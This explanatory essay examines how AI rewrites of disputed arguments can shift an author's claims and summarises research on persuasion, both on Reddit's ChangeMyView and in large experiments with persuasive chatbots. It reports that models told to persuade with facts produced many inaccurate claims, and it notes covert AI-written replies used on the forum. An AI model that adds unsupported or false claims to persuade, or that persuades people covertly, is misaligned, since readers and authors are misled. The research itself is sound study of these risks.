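# Risks When AI Systems Rewrite Contested Arguments to Make Them More Persuasive

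## What can change when an argument is rewritten

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can rewrite a text on request. People use them to fix grammar, cut length, adjust tone and make arguments more convincing to readers who disagree. This is part of what researchers call AI-mediated communication, in which an AI system writes, edits, summarises or explains the messages people send one another. On a disputed question, such as immigration, drug policy or the dangers of AI itself, a rewrite may be more persuasive because it states the same view more clearly or because it states a different view. Telling which has happened requires some account of what an argument contains.

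A rewrite is an AI-made new version of a person's text that stands in for the original. A language model does not normally make one the way an editor with a pencil would, crossing out a word and leaving the rest. It takes in the instruction and the original as one long sequence, then produces a new text piece by piece, each piece a word or part of a word. At every step it computes how probable each possible next piece is, given the instruction, the original and the output so far, and selects one, usually from among the likeliest. So a "may" in the original survives only if the model generates "may" again, or something equivalent. Training makes faithful copying likely, but nothing in the procedure holds the word in place. (Some editing tools get round this by asking the model only for a list of replacements, which leaves all other words untouched.)

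A model told to preserve meaning may still change it. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) told a model to reword short passages while keeping every factual proposition and qualification. Each passage also included one sentence that Kaliutau had deliberately altered and that the model had to copy exactly. In a review of 24 of the rewrites, 20 showed a possible change of meaning beyond the deliberate one. This is not a reliable estimate of how often meaning changes in everyday use, because the sample was small and came from a single model, the task required heavy rewording, and "possible" change is a broad category.

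People who want help with a disputed argument tend to ask for softening, simplifying or steelmanning. Softening makes an argument less hostile or more acceptable to its opponents. Simplifying makes it shorter or easier to follow. Steelmanning restates a position, often someone else's, in its strongest form, the opposite of a straw man, which misrepresents an opponent's view to make it easier to refute. A single request can combine these, as in "make this punchier and less preachy".

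### The parts of an argument

Suppose a resident writes to a town council: "You should probably close Mill Lane to cars at weekends, unless the bus company objects, because injuries there have gone up since the bypass opened. The police logged nine last year." The conclusion is that the council should close the lane, and the resident's stance is in favour, though not strongly. "Probably" shows how certain the resident is. The scope is one lane, at weekends, on the condition that the bus company doesn't object. The rise in injuries is a premise. The police figure is weak evidence for it, since one year's count cannot show a rise. The step from premise to conclusion relies on the unstated assumption that closing a road is a sensible response to injuries on it.

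Each of these is a commitment, something the text binds its author to. Words that limit a commitment, such as "probably", "at weekends" and "unless", are qualifiers. Certainty can differ from strength of stance, though the two are easy to confuse. For example, a person can be quite sure that a closure would be a very slight improvement.

Finding these parts already takes interpretation. *A New Approach to Charity*, a chapter on how to analyse arguments, lists six decisions a reader has to make: whether the passage contains an argument, which sentences are premises and which the conclusion, what the ambiguous terms mean, what standard of inference applies, whether the author left something unstated, and if so, what. Any rewrite depends on answers to all six, and people who see only the rewrite don't see the alternatives.

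Softening and simplifying an argument would be of little concern if they changed only its tone, order and vocabulary, but they can also change what it claims. The philosopher Paul Grice drew roughly this distinction in *Logic and Conversation* (1975), which sets out the maxims that speakers normally follow in a cooperative conversation. He put truth and adequate evidence under Quality, and brevity, orderliness and the avoidance of obscurity under Manner, which concerns how a speaker says something rather than what the speaker says.

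Style and content can't always be separated, though. "Perhaps" can be a courtesy ("perhaps you should see a doctor") or express real doubt, so an editor who deletes it as padding may remove the writer's uncertainty. A concession such as "critics are right that this would be expensive" sounds gracious but also makes a claim about cost. Even order can matter, since "careful but slow" and "slow but careful" list the same two traits but imply different recommendations. Brevity, which Grice files under Manner, also conflicts with keeping qualifiers, because they add words.

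### A test of preserved content

Stalnaker's account of assertion provides a workable test. In *Assertion Revisited*, which looks back on his 1978 paper, he describes an assertion as a proposal to exclude certain possibilities. The speaker asks listeners to set aside any situation still open in the conversation in which the claim is false. If they accept, the claim joins what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Assertion* calls the common ground, and the participants take it for granted in the rest of the conversation.

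Two texts therefore have the same content when they exclude the same situations. Kaliutau's check is to look for a situation that the source allows but the rewrite rules out. If a rewrite changes "roughly 1.5 percent water" to "exactly 1.5 percent", a true value of 1.49 percent fits the source but contradicts the rewrite. Changing "the effect may persist" to "the effect will persist" rules out the effect vanishing, and changing "often" to "always" rules out exceptions. A reader can do this check by comparing the two texts, without knowing the actual water content.

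Detecting softening requires the reverse check, which looks for a situation that the rewrite allows and the source rules out. S is the set of situations the source allows, and R is the set the rewrite allows. If the two sets are equal, the rewrite has preserved the content. If they differ, the rewrite is stronger than the source when R lies wholly inside S, and weaker when S lies wholly inside R. If each set contains a situation the other lacks, the rewrite has replaced the original claim with a different one.

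Making a claim stronger in a rewrite is a fault even when the stronger claim is true, because the rewrite adds no evidence for it. Under one of Grice's maxims of Quality, speakers should not say "that for which you lack adequate evidence". For example, changing "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent" requires a better measurement, which rewriting does not provide.

Checking only whether statements are true misses some of an author's commitments. Grice's example is "He is an Englishman; he is, therefore, brave." The word "therefore" commits the speaker to the view that bravery follows from being English, yet Grice did not think the sentence would be strictly false if it did not follow. Replacing "therefore" with "and" keeps the two stated facts but removes the reasoning. So a comparison of the original and the rewrite has to cover everything the author is committed to, including the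 step from premise to conclusion.

Probabilities need similar care. "A 10 percent chance of rain" is consistent with both rain and a dry day, but it rules out a state of the evidence in which 1 percent or 60 percent would be the reasonable estimate. Refining the test cannot remove the problem of vague words, because two careful readers can disagree about whether "frequently" preserves "often". Even with a sound test, automated judges often accept a changed qualifier when the prose around it has changed too.

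### Charity, Rapoport's rules and steelmanning

Steelmanning is related to the older principle of charity. The philosopher Neil Wilson named the principle in 1959 while working on how to tell which person or thing a name refers to when a speaker uses it. He proposed picking the candidate that makes the largest number of the speaker's statements true. W. V. Quine applied the idea to translating an unknown language. Donald Davidson went further and held that we cannot understand other people at all unless we take them to be right about most things. The principle then entered textbooks on reasoning as a more modest rule for reading arguments in one's own language. Michael Scriven tells students to make a passage mean "something that a sensible person would be more likely to have really meant".

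*A New Approach to Charity* objects to the strong form of that advice, which is to make every argument as rational as possible when interpreting it. In the chapter's example, a newspaper columnist who defended Olympic boycotts in 1984, despite their drawbacks, wrote that every totalitarian regime seeks dominion over its neighbours. Strong charity would change "every" to "most". This makes the claim easier to defend, but it is no longer what the columnist told a large readership, some of whom may have accepted the bolder version. The chapter instead recommends moderate charity, which means preferring the more plausible reading only when the wording, context and other evidence support the possible readings equally.

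Jonathan Adler made a serious case for strengthening an argument before judging it. He argued that we study arguments to find out whether their conclusions are true, and that the strongest version of an argument gives the most severe test. The chapter's answer seems right to me. Once the interpreter has altered the premises, the test shows whether the conclusion follows from the altered premises, not whether the author's argument works. *Charity for moral reasons?* (Stevens, 2021) reports that argumentation theorists still disagree more broadly about whether arguers owe each other charity, how much, and in what form.

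[Correction to the paragraph above: the sentence on Adler should begin "The chapter's answer is persuasive: once the interpreter has altered the premises, ...". The words "seems right to me-too readers of other people's prose" are a slip and should be deleted.]

A second source of steelmanning is a set of debating rules that the philosopher Daniel Dennett credited to the social psychologist and game theorist Anatol Rapoport. The Marginalian's *How to Criticize with Kindness* (2014) reprints them from Dennett's book *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking*. A critic should begin by restating the target's position so clearly and fairly that the target says, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way." The critic then lists points of agreement, mentions anything learned from the target, and only after that may criticize. The first rule allows the critic to improve the wording,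 but the person who holds the view judges whether the restatement succeeds.

Improving an argument requires no such verdict. *Expanded Notes on Charity*, a set of notes on critical thinking, gives two reasons to be charitable. The person who made the argument is more likely to approve of the result, and criticism looks best when it addresses the argument's strongest form. These aims can require different rewrites, because the strongest case for a policy may rest on a premise that its supporters reject.

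Bensinger argues in *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche* that what a person believes is a question of fact, and that swapping in a better belief makes it harder to understand the person or to notice the mistake. He prefers the Ideological Turing Test, Bryan Caplan's name for stating an opposing view as persuasively as its supporters would. He also quotes Holden Karnofsky, who complained that steelman versions of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views".

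A reply, *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, argues that someone who mainly wants the truth will repair a flawed criticism and learn from the repaired version, much as a programmer accepts a colleague's suggested code with a few changes. This is a good defence of steelmanning as a way to think, but it applies poorly to a rewrite that replaces the original, because the reader, unlike the two programmers, usually can't see what changed or who changed it.

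The author's approval is also an imperfect check. An author may approve a rewrite without reading it closely, or may like a new premise enough to adopt it. In the second case, the rewrite matches what the author thinks now but not what they thought before reading it.

### A constructed example

The following argument is an invented example, and so are its three rewrites; no model produced them.

> **Original.** If companies keep releasing AI systems that nobody can reliably control, I put the chance of a catastrophe this century at about 10 percent. My main reason is that some models have ignored instructions in safety tests. I therefore lean towards an international pause on training larger models, though I doubt that governments could enforce one.

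> **Softened.** Most AI developers want to build AI safely, and the technology will bring real benefits. Still, some models have ignored instructions in safety tests, so there may be some chance of serious harm this century if companies keep releasing systems that nobody can reliably control. An international pause on training larger models therefore seems worth discussing, though it would be hard to enforce.

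> **Simplified.** AI could cause a catastrophe this century because companies cannot control it. Models already ignore instructions. We need an international pause on training larger models.

> **Steelmanned.** If companies keep releasing AI systems that nobody can reliably control, the chance of a catastrophe this century is about 10 percent, and a catastrophe could not be undone. Some models have ignored instructions in safety tests, and more capable ones would be harder to correct. Governments should therefore agree on an international pause on training larger models. They could enforce it by monitoring the few data centres able to train them.

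| Commitment in the original | Softened | Simplified | Steelmanned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition: companies keep releasing uncontrollable systems | Kept | Dropped; now a statement of fact | Kept |
| Chance of about 10 percent | Dropped; "some chance" | Dropped; "could" | Kept |
| The outcome is a catastrophe | Dropped; "serious harm" | Kept | Kept |
| Evidence: some models, in safety tests | Kept | Dropped both limits | Kept |
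| "Therefore": the risk supports the pause | Kept | Dropped; left to the reader | Kept, with new premises |
| The author only leans towards a pause | Dropped; "worth discussing" | Dropped; "we need" | Dropped; "should" |
| Doubt that governments could enforce it | Weakened; "hard" | Dropped | Dropped; the opposite added |
| Commitments added | Developers mean well; AI brings benefits | Companies cannot control AI now | Harm is irreversible; larger models are harder to correct; monitoring would work |

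A rewrite has changed an argument's claims if one version could be true while the other is false. Someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand can accept the softened version's "some chance" but must reject the original's 10 percent. If companies can control their present systems, the simplified version is false, but the original still stands because it only covers what follows if they release systems they cannot control. If governments sign a pause and cannot enforce it, the steelmanned version is wrong about something the original got right.

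The steelmanned version is arguably the best argument of the four. It keeps the number, the condition and the evidence, so a reader who quickly compared it with the original would think it faithful, but it reverses the author's view of whether the remedy can work.

### Three separate harms

A rewrite that changes what an author is committed to can harm the author, who then has to defend the new position. A critic who reads the steelmanned version will ask how data centres would be monitored, though the author never believed such monitoring would work. Authors who ask for a rewrite can protect themselves by comparing it with their draft, but people can't do this when someone else has asked a model to restate their views.

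A rewrite can mislead readers even when the author accepts it. Suppose the author publishes the simplified version because it is only a leaflet. Its readers will still conclude that people worried about AI are more certain of the danger, and of the remedy, than this author is. Later writers may also repeat the claims as strongly as the leaflet states them. Kaliutau cites a 2014 study by Sumner and colleagues of news about correlational health research. When a university's press release overstated a causal claim, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when the release did not. The study was observational and concerned press officers and journalists, not AI, but its findings are consistent with this worry.

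The harm to the public comes from the combined effect of many rewritten texts. Stance drift is the difference between the stance an author meant and the stance a reader recovers after AI has handled the text. If drift goes in random directions, much of it cancels out across a large debate. Directional bias, a tendency of rewrites to move texts towards the same side whoever wrote them, does not cancel out. Suppose stances are measured on a scale from −10 to +10, and rewriting adds to each text an independent random error of typically 2 points and a shared shift of 0.3 points. Across 10,000 texts, the random errors move the average by only about 0.02 points (2 divided by the square root of 10,000), while the shared shift moves it by 0.3. An author would be unlikely to notice a shift that small, and a reader of a single text could not. Detecting it requires comparing many originals with their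 rewrites, from authors on both sides of the question.

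## What goes with changed minds in online debate

An AI tool meant to make arguments more persuasive needs information about what persuades people. Researchers can seldom observe people changing their minds in ordinary conversation, because people rarely announce it. Much of what researchers know about persuasion between strangers online therefore comes from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum whose rules ask people to say when their view has changed.

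### How the forum records a change of mind

On ChangeMyView, the person who starts a discussion (the poster) states a view they hold, gives their reasons in at least 500 characters, and must be ready to start answering replies within three hours. The people who reply (the challengers) must dispute some part of the view or ask a clarifying question, and moderators enforce a ban on rudeness. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster answers it with the Greek letter delta (Δ) and explains how and why the view changed. A program called DeltaBot confirms the delta and keeps a public leaderboard.

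*Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) explains why ChangeMyView suits research. Several people try to change one person's mind by responding to the same stated reasons, and that person then identifies the reply that succeeded. Other debate sites lacked this combination. In *ChangeMyView Through Concessions*, Musi, Ghosh and Muresan (2018) still knew of no other dataset in which participants had marked what persuaded them.

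A delta can represent different amounts of change. Under the forum's rules, posters should award one when their view has changed "in some way". A poster who wanted every zoo closed should award a delta whether they now exempt zoos that breed endangered species or think zoos are fine. Researchers don't always use such a broad definition. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) has language models predict deltas, and its prompt defines the change as "a total shift or a substantial adjustment".

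Deltas seem to reflect more than politeness. In *On the Relation Between Opinion Change and Information Consumption on Reddit*, Petruzzellis, Monti and colleagues (2022) tracked which of 51 social and political forums people took part in before and after posting on ChangeMyView. For a handful of these forums, people who had awarded a delta were significantly more likely to join or leave. For example, their chance of leaving the forum for Donald Trump's supporters was roughly 20% higher. But deltas don't capture changes of mind that come weeks later or that the poster keeps private, and researchers can learn little from them about the many people who only read.

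Deltas are also rare. *The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild* (Na and DeDeo, 2022) found that roughly 1% of 5.8 million replies had changed someone's view. A feature that raises the chance of a delta by half would therefore bring it to only about 1.5%.

### Two replies to the same post

Tan and colleagues collected about 20,600 of the forum's discussions from January 2013 to August 2015 and set aside roughly the last four months to test their predictions. Some of their findings do not concern wording. In discussions with at least ten challengers, the first two to reply were three times as likely to earn a delta as the tenth. The pattern also held among people challenging a view for the first time, which suggests that experienced users replying sooner does not fully explain it. Some back-and-forth with the poster was associated with success, but extended exchanges were associated with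 failure. Challengers who wrote five replies in one exchange succeeded about once in 3,000 cases, and none of the 129 who wrote six or more succeeded.

To study language, they paired each successful challenger with an unsuccessful one who had answered the same post in similar words. They measured similarity with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of different words two texts share by the number that appear in either:

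J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If one reply uses 60 different words, the other uses 80, and they share 20, the index is 20/120, or about 0.17. The calculation ignores very common words such as "the". Each winner's partner was the failed reply with the highest index. This gave 3,456 pairs for analysis and another 807 for testing.

The best predictor of which reply succeeded was how little of its vocabulary came from the original post. Successful replies tended to be longer, so they had more words in common with the post in total. Relative to their length, though, they shared fewer content words with it and more very common words such as "the". This may be because new content words signal new information or a new angle. Later authors have sometimes reported this finding backwards. Dambanemuya, Romero and Horvát (2023), in *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions*, credit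 Tan and colleagues with showing that high similarity predicts success. Yet in their own figures, 24.5% of the words in persuasive challengers' arguments also appear in the post, against 28.5% for unpersuasive ones.

Longer replies won more often, which makes other differences harder to interpret, because a longer text contains more of almost any feature. Tan and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison after cutting the longer opening reply in each pair to the length of the shorter one. The winning replies still linked more to outside sources, used calmer words and overlapped less with the post's content words.

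Winning replies contained more hedges, such as "it could be the case", but Tan and colleagues do not list hedging among the features that held up at equal length. They also warn that cutting a text can hide a real effect. The averages that Dambanemuya and colleagues report suggest that length explains most of the difference. Persuasive challengers used on average 8.0 hedges in 441 words and unpersuasive ones 5.7 in 305, or 1.8 and 1.9 per hundred words. The forum data therefore offer little support for adding hedges to make a text more persuasive.

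On the pairs held back for testing, a reply's overlap with the post alone predicted the winner 65.1% of the time. A standard method based on which words a reply contains was right 59.6% of the time, word count alone did about as well, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. These patterns are real, but predictions based on overlap were still wrong for about a third of the pairs.

Matching replies by vocabulary keeps the topic roughly the same so that differences in wording stand out, but it does not keep the argument the same. In one pair from the paper, the poster wants drivers to choose their own speed unless they drive recklessly. One challenger asks who would define "reckless" and how courts would assign blame after a crash. The other argues that speed limits let drivers predict how fast the cars around them will be going, and describes coming up behind someone doing 40 on a highway.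 The second challenger won the delta. That reply may have won because of its style or its argument, and the method cannot separate the two.

### Concessions, stories and reasons

In *Change My View?*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) studied rhetorical strategies in 3,051 of the discussions that Tan and colleagues had released. A language model described the strategies in each reply in a word or two, producing more than 1,700 phrases. Another pass grouped the phrases, the researchers revised the groups, and a model then marked each of ten strategies as present or absent in every reply. The researchers used logistic regression to relate these marks to deltas. A positive coefficient means that replies using a strategy were more likely to receive a delta, after adjusting for the other strategies.

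Conceding and compromising had the largest coefficient, +0.86, followed by building empathy and rapport at +0.39. Three strategies were associated with failure: deflecting attention (−0.48), challenging the poster's assumptions and arguments (−0.37) and, more weakly, using logic and evidence (−0.16). In a plain logistic regression, +0.86 would multiply the odds of a delta by about 2.4, but this is only a rough guide because a strategy's effect in this model can also vary with a language model's forecast for the discussion.

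The paper's abstract also lists attacks on credibility as harmful moves, but none of the ten strategies covers only these attacks. "Questioning authority" falls under challenging, while personal attacks fall under emotional appeals, which made no detectable difference (+0.02). The result for logic and evidence also calls for caution because, as the paper acknowledges, the label may include replies that mention evidence without using it well.

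The result for concessions conflicts with an earlier one. Musi and colleagues had annotators examine about 3,400 uses of "but", "though", "however" and "while", and decide which introduced an argumentative concession, in which a speaker grants a point and then makes another that weighs against it. These concessions were almost equally common in winning and losing replies. Different definitions may explain part of the conflict, because Freeborn and colleagues also count offers of compromise and attempts to find common ground. Musi and colleagues also tried their method on Yahoo news comments, where outside raters had judged which comments contained persuasive language. Concessions were more common in those comments than in the rest. "Yes, but" may therefore sound persuasive to onlookers without doing much to persuade the person it is addressed to.

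The +0.86 could also arise because challengers who make concessions disagreed less with the poster to begin with. A challenger who grants most of a post and disputes one detail is asking the poster to give up very little, and a small change earns the same delta as a large one.

Stories have a clearer association with changed minds. In *ARGUS*, Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues (2026) had seven students judge whether each of 620 posts and comments contained a story. The students also rated narrative features from 1 to 5, including how far a text arouses curiosity by leaving out details of past events. The researchers trained classifiers on these ratings and ran them on 963,253 comments. After allowing for comment length and differences between users, comments with a story score one standard deviation higher had 1.57 times the odds of a delta, which would turn a 1% chance into about 1.6%. The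 multiplier was 1.82 for curiosity, 1.16 for suspense and 0.89 for surprise.

Some of these figures are fragile. The multiplier for surprise rose to 1.51 when surprise was recorded simply as present or absent, so the direction of the effect depends on the coding. Earlier studies of the same forum found weaker effects of storytelling. *ARGUS* compares winning comments with all the others, not with matched replies to the same post. Half of the comments in the corpus have 59 words or fewer, so the story score may partly reflect the difference between serious attempts to persuade and passing remarks.

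Na and DeDeo used a statistical method to group 1,506 words and word pairs into six clusters of terms that tend to occur together, then classified each reply's reasoning by its dominant cluster. Replies dominated by causes and examples were 23% more likely than average to earn a delta, and those dominated by personal experience were 20% more likely. Replies dominated by deductive arguments were 20% less likely, and those dominated by disputes about relevance were 19% less likely. On average, 1.35% of replies earned a delta, compared with about 1.7% of those dominated by causes and examples.

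Changed minds also go with shared values, according to *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh, 2026). The researchers had a language model rate each comment on 19 values, such as achievement and concern for others. How well two people's values matched in their opening exchange did not predict a delta, but how well they matched across everything both wrote did. Each standard deviation of mismatch went with about 32% lower odds of a delta. Because this second measure includes later comments, some of the agreement may have come from posters who had already started to change their minds.

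### What a tool could change

Some of these features are part of an argument's presentation and others are part of its content. The table sorts them by whether a rewriting tool could add more of them without changing the author's commitments.

| Feature | Association with deltas | Could a tool add it and keep the commitments? |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs, italics, bullet lists | More in winning replies, partly because they are longer (Tan and colleagues) | Yes |
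| Calmer words | Holds at equal length (Tan and colleagues) | Usually, though "harm" claims less than "disaster" |
| A story told so as to arouse curiosity | Odds × 1.82 (Nabhani and colleagues) | Yes, if the author supplied the story |
| Words that the post did not use | Best single clue (Tan and colleagues) | Synonyms, yes; new considerations, no |
| Length | Picks the winner about 60% of the time (Tan and colleagues) | Only by repeating or spelling out what is there |
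| Empathy | +0.39 (Freeborn and colleagues) | Thanks, yes; "I share your worry", only if true |
| Hedges | More in total, about the same per word (Dambanemuya and colleagues) | Only where they are courtesies |
| Concessions | +0.86 (Freeborn and colleagues); no clear difference (Musi and colleagues) | Rarely |
| Links to sources | Holds at equal length (Tan and colleagues) | No |
| Causes and examples; personal experience | +23%; +20% (Na and DeDeo) | No |
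| Appeals to the reader's values | Odds × 0.68 for mismatch (Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh) | No, because they give new reasons |

The figures come from different models, so they can't be ranked. Still, few items on the list are purely presentation. A tool designed to earn deltas would soon run out of formatting to improve and would have to start changing the content.

Rewriting an argument to appeal to different values can change the author's reasons while seeming to change only the framing. Suppose someone opposes a new road because it would destroy a wood, and a tool rewrites the case around the cost to taxpayers. The conclusion is the same, but the author now has to defend a reason they may never have held. Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh suggest tools for what they call value translation, which would help people connect their arguments to what the other person cares about. They add that such tools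 should help both sides reflect and should not come across as manipulative.

### Adding a concession for the author

One objection to persuasive rewriting is that a tool puts claims in the author's mouth when it adds concessions or hedges because they persuade. Suppose a tool rewrites the letter from the resident who wanted Mill Lane closed to cars at weekends, adding, "You're right that the shops would lose trade, but injuries have gone up." In the account that Musi and colleagues adopt, conceding a point means acknowledging that it is valid. The original letter left open whether shops would gain from a quieter street, and the rewrite rules that out. The council could then correctly cite the resident's letter as accepting that shops would suffer.

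The objection needs rewording for hedges, because adding one changes what the resident is committed to by weakening a claim rather than adding one. If the tool changes "injuries there have gone up" to "injuries there may have gone up", it withdraws the claim that injuries have risen and expresses a doubt that the resident does not have.

The objection does not apply to some concessions. "Even if the shops lost some trade" grants the point only for the sake of argument. It commits the resident to supporting the lane's closure in that case, but the original letter nearly did so already, since its only condition concerned the bus company. The resident might also believe that shops would suffer and have left it out. A tool cannot learn this from the letter, but it could ask the resident.

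A defender of such tools might reply that the concession is only a courtesy that shows the writer has listened. Whether that reply holds depends on why concessions go with deltas. If posters respond to respect, a tool could add "I can see why you'd worry about the shops" and leave the rest of the argument alone. If they respond because the challenger is asking them to give up less, an added concession can persuade only by moving the author towards the other side. Freeborn and colleagues put conceding points, offering compromises and finding common ground in one category, so their result cannot separate these explanations. The objection still stands, at least for concessions of fact.

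### Who uses the forum, and what else differs

The people who award deltas have asked strangers to argue with them, unlike the readers of a rewritten leaflet or opinion article. Petruzzellis and colleagues found that ChangeMyView participants were also unusually active, having taken part in 107 Reddit forums on average, compared with 46 for users of a large general forum. Even after inviting arguments, about 70% of posters awarded no delta in the busier discussions that Tan and colleagues examined.

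Readers' tastes also differ between forums. Na and DeDeo compared ChangeMyView with LessWrong, a site where people often discuss the dangers of AI. LessWrong has no deltas, so they compared readers' votes. Arguments about probability scored close to average on ChangeMyView but clearly below average on LessWrong.

The studies are less independent than their number suggests, because Musi, Dambanemuya, Freeborn, Nabhani and Vuyyuru, with their respective colleagues, all used the discussions from 2013 to 2015 that Tan and colleagues had released. Sengupta, S I and colleagues (2026) used them too in *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*, which describes an AI system that proposes and tests hypotheses. The system again found that early replies do better (19.9% succeeded, against 9.5%) and that concessions are associated with success. Such agreement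 shows that a pattern holds up under different methods of analysis, but not that it would appear among other people or in other years.

Tan and colleagues state that they make no causal claims about what they observed. Sengupta and colleagues give an example from US Congress speeches of how a phrase can mislead. Most uses of "I ask unanimous consent" come from the majority party. The phrase looked like a strong sign of a Republican speaker because 95% of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority. In sessions with a Democratic majority, the association reversed.

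A concession on ChangeMyView could mislead in the same way. The person who wrote it chose that post, read it and found something in it to agree with, and any of these might have earned the delta, rather than the wording of the concession. Separating the effect of the wording from the effect of the person who chose it requires random assignment. University of Zurich researchers later tried this on the forum, using AI-written replies and without telling its users.

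## Experiments on what makes AI-written arguments persuasive

Randomly assigning people to receive different arguments lets researchers attribute later differences in opinion to the arguments. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports what are probably the largest experiments of this kind on AI. Its three experiments involved 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with a model instructed to argue for a fixed position, and then rated the statement again. The persuasive effect is the difference in average final rating between these participants and a control group who had no such conversation. It was 9.4 points in the average condition.

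Some participants instead read a single 200-word message written by a model. This was the closest these experiments came to testing rewritten text, but the models wrote the messages from scratch and had no human draft to stay faithful to. Conversations with GPT-4o moved opinion 2.94 points further than its messages did (41% more), and conversations with GPT-4.5 moved it 3.60 points further (52% more). These figures imply that the messages alone moved readers by about 7 points.

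### What made the models more persuasive

| What varied | Change in effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | +1.59 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | +3.50 |
| Picking each reply for predicted persuasiveness | +2.32 in open models; +0.63 in commercial ones |
| Training on earlier persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not distinguishable from zero) |
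| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.29 |
| Giving the model information about the participant | +0.43 |

Post-training is the further training that developers give a model after it has learned to predict text. OpenAI's August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o differed in post-training, though outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed. The difference in persuasiveness between the two versions was larger than the 3.19 points that Hackenburg and colleagues would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

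The researchers also tried post-training aimed directly at persuasion. They trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o.

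Personalizing the arguments had little effect. The models received each participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some conditions also details such as age and political party, but no method of using this information increased persuasion by more than a point.

### More claims, fewer of them accurate

The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight prompts. One was simply an instruction to be as persuasive as possible, and others included a recommended technique such as storytelling. The most effective prompt was an instruction to present facts and evidence, which produced an effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the basic prompt. This is in tension with the ChangeMyView results, in which stories were associated with changing people's minds, while appeals to logic and evidence were weakly associated with failing to do so.

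To find out why the information prompt worked, Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 under the information prompt and fewer than 10 under the others. Across prompts, each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. The correlation was 0.76, but its 95% interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99, so the link could be weak or nearly perfect. The experiments also randomised the prompts, not the number of claims, so other changes the prompts made to the conversations could explain the link.

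A later experiment tested the effect of the number of claims more directly. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI was more persuasive than elite competitive debaters, even after the debaters had practised against it. When the researchers made some of the AI systems write at human speed and cut their average reply from 294 words to 55, claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, the persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, and the AI's lead over the debaters disappeared. Speed and length changed along with the number of claims, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of claims, although they predicted persuasion better than word count did. The AI systems also used fewer hedges than the human persuaders, but adjusting for hedges and emphatic words did not reduce the AI's advantage. This result gives little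 reason to think that a tool must delete an author's qualifiers to make an argument more persuasive.

The information prompt does not make every model more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same prompt in conversations about immigration and the US minimum wage. In the first experiment, it was no better overall than a plain request to persuade. It reduced GPT-4.1's effect on the share of people who took the chatbot's side from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points, and made little difference to the other three models.

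In the UK experiments, the information prompt persuaded best but also made the models less accurate. Another model searched the web and rated each of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100, and claims that scored above 50 counted as accurate. On a sample of 198 messages, these ratings correlated strongly (0.84) with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, 62% were accurate under the information prompt and 78% under the others. With the information prompt, GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The newer GPT-4o was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older, less persuasive version.

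In the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues expected to be most persuasive, the effect reached 15.9 points. The AI made an average of 22.1 claims in each of these conversations, and 29.7% of the claims were inaccurate. Across all conditions, it averaged 5.6 claims per conversation, of which 16.0% were inaccurate. The conversations expected to be most persuasive therefore contained between six and seven inaccurate claims on average, compared with about one across all conditions.

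Inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause. Telling one model to make up information did not make it more persuasive, though this was a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Across the other conditions, inaccurate claims also did not add to persuasion once the total number of claims was taken into account. Greater accuracy does not always reduce persuasion either. Training models on earlier persuasive conversations made them 4.9 percentage points more accurate without a detectable change in how persuasive they were. Inaccuracy probably tends to accompany persuasion because a model asked for a great many facts runs out of reliable ones.

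Participants in the 2026 experiments were poor at noticing inaccurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". Errors may also be more common on one side of a debate. *AI chatbots can persuade voters to change their minds* (2025), a comment in *Nature*, warns that chatbots' facts are less reliable when they support right-wing positions. If that holds for rewriting, authors on that side would have more false claims added to their arguments.

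### What this implies for rewriting

None of these experiments involved rewriting. The models had to find their own reasons for a position, whereas a model rewriting a letter already has the author's reasons and often an instruction to preserve the meaning, so what follows is an inference.

Suppose the resident who wants Mill Lane closed to cars at weekends asks a model to make the letter more persuasive. The letter's only figure is the nine injuries police logged last year. A model that persuades by supplying facts might add that similar closures have cut injuries by a third, that most shoppers arrive on foot, and that the diversion adds only two minutes to a bus journey. Each addition commits the resident to a claim the original letter didn't make, and some may be false. If each has a 62% chance of being accurate, as with the newer GPT-4o under the information prompt, and errors are independent,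 the chance that all three are accurate is 0.62³, or about 24%. If each has an 81% chance, the chance that all three are accurate rises to about 53%.

Even if all three additions were true, the resident would have to defend evidence they had never seen, unless they noticed the additions and checked them first. Authors are least likely to do this when they asked only for better wording.

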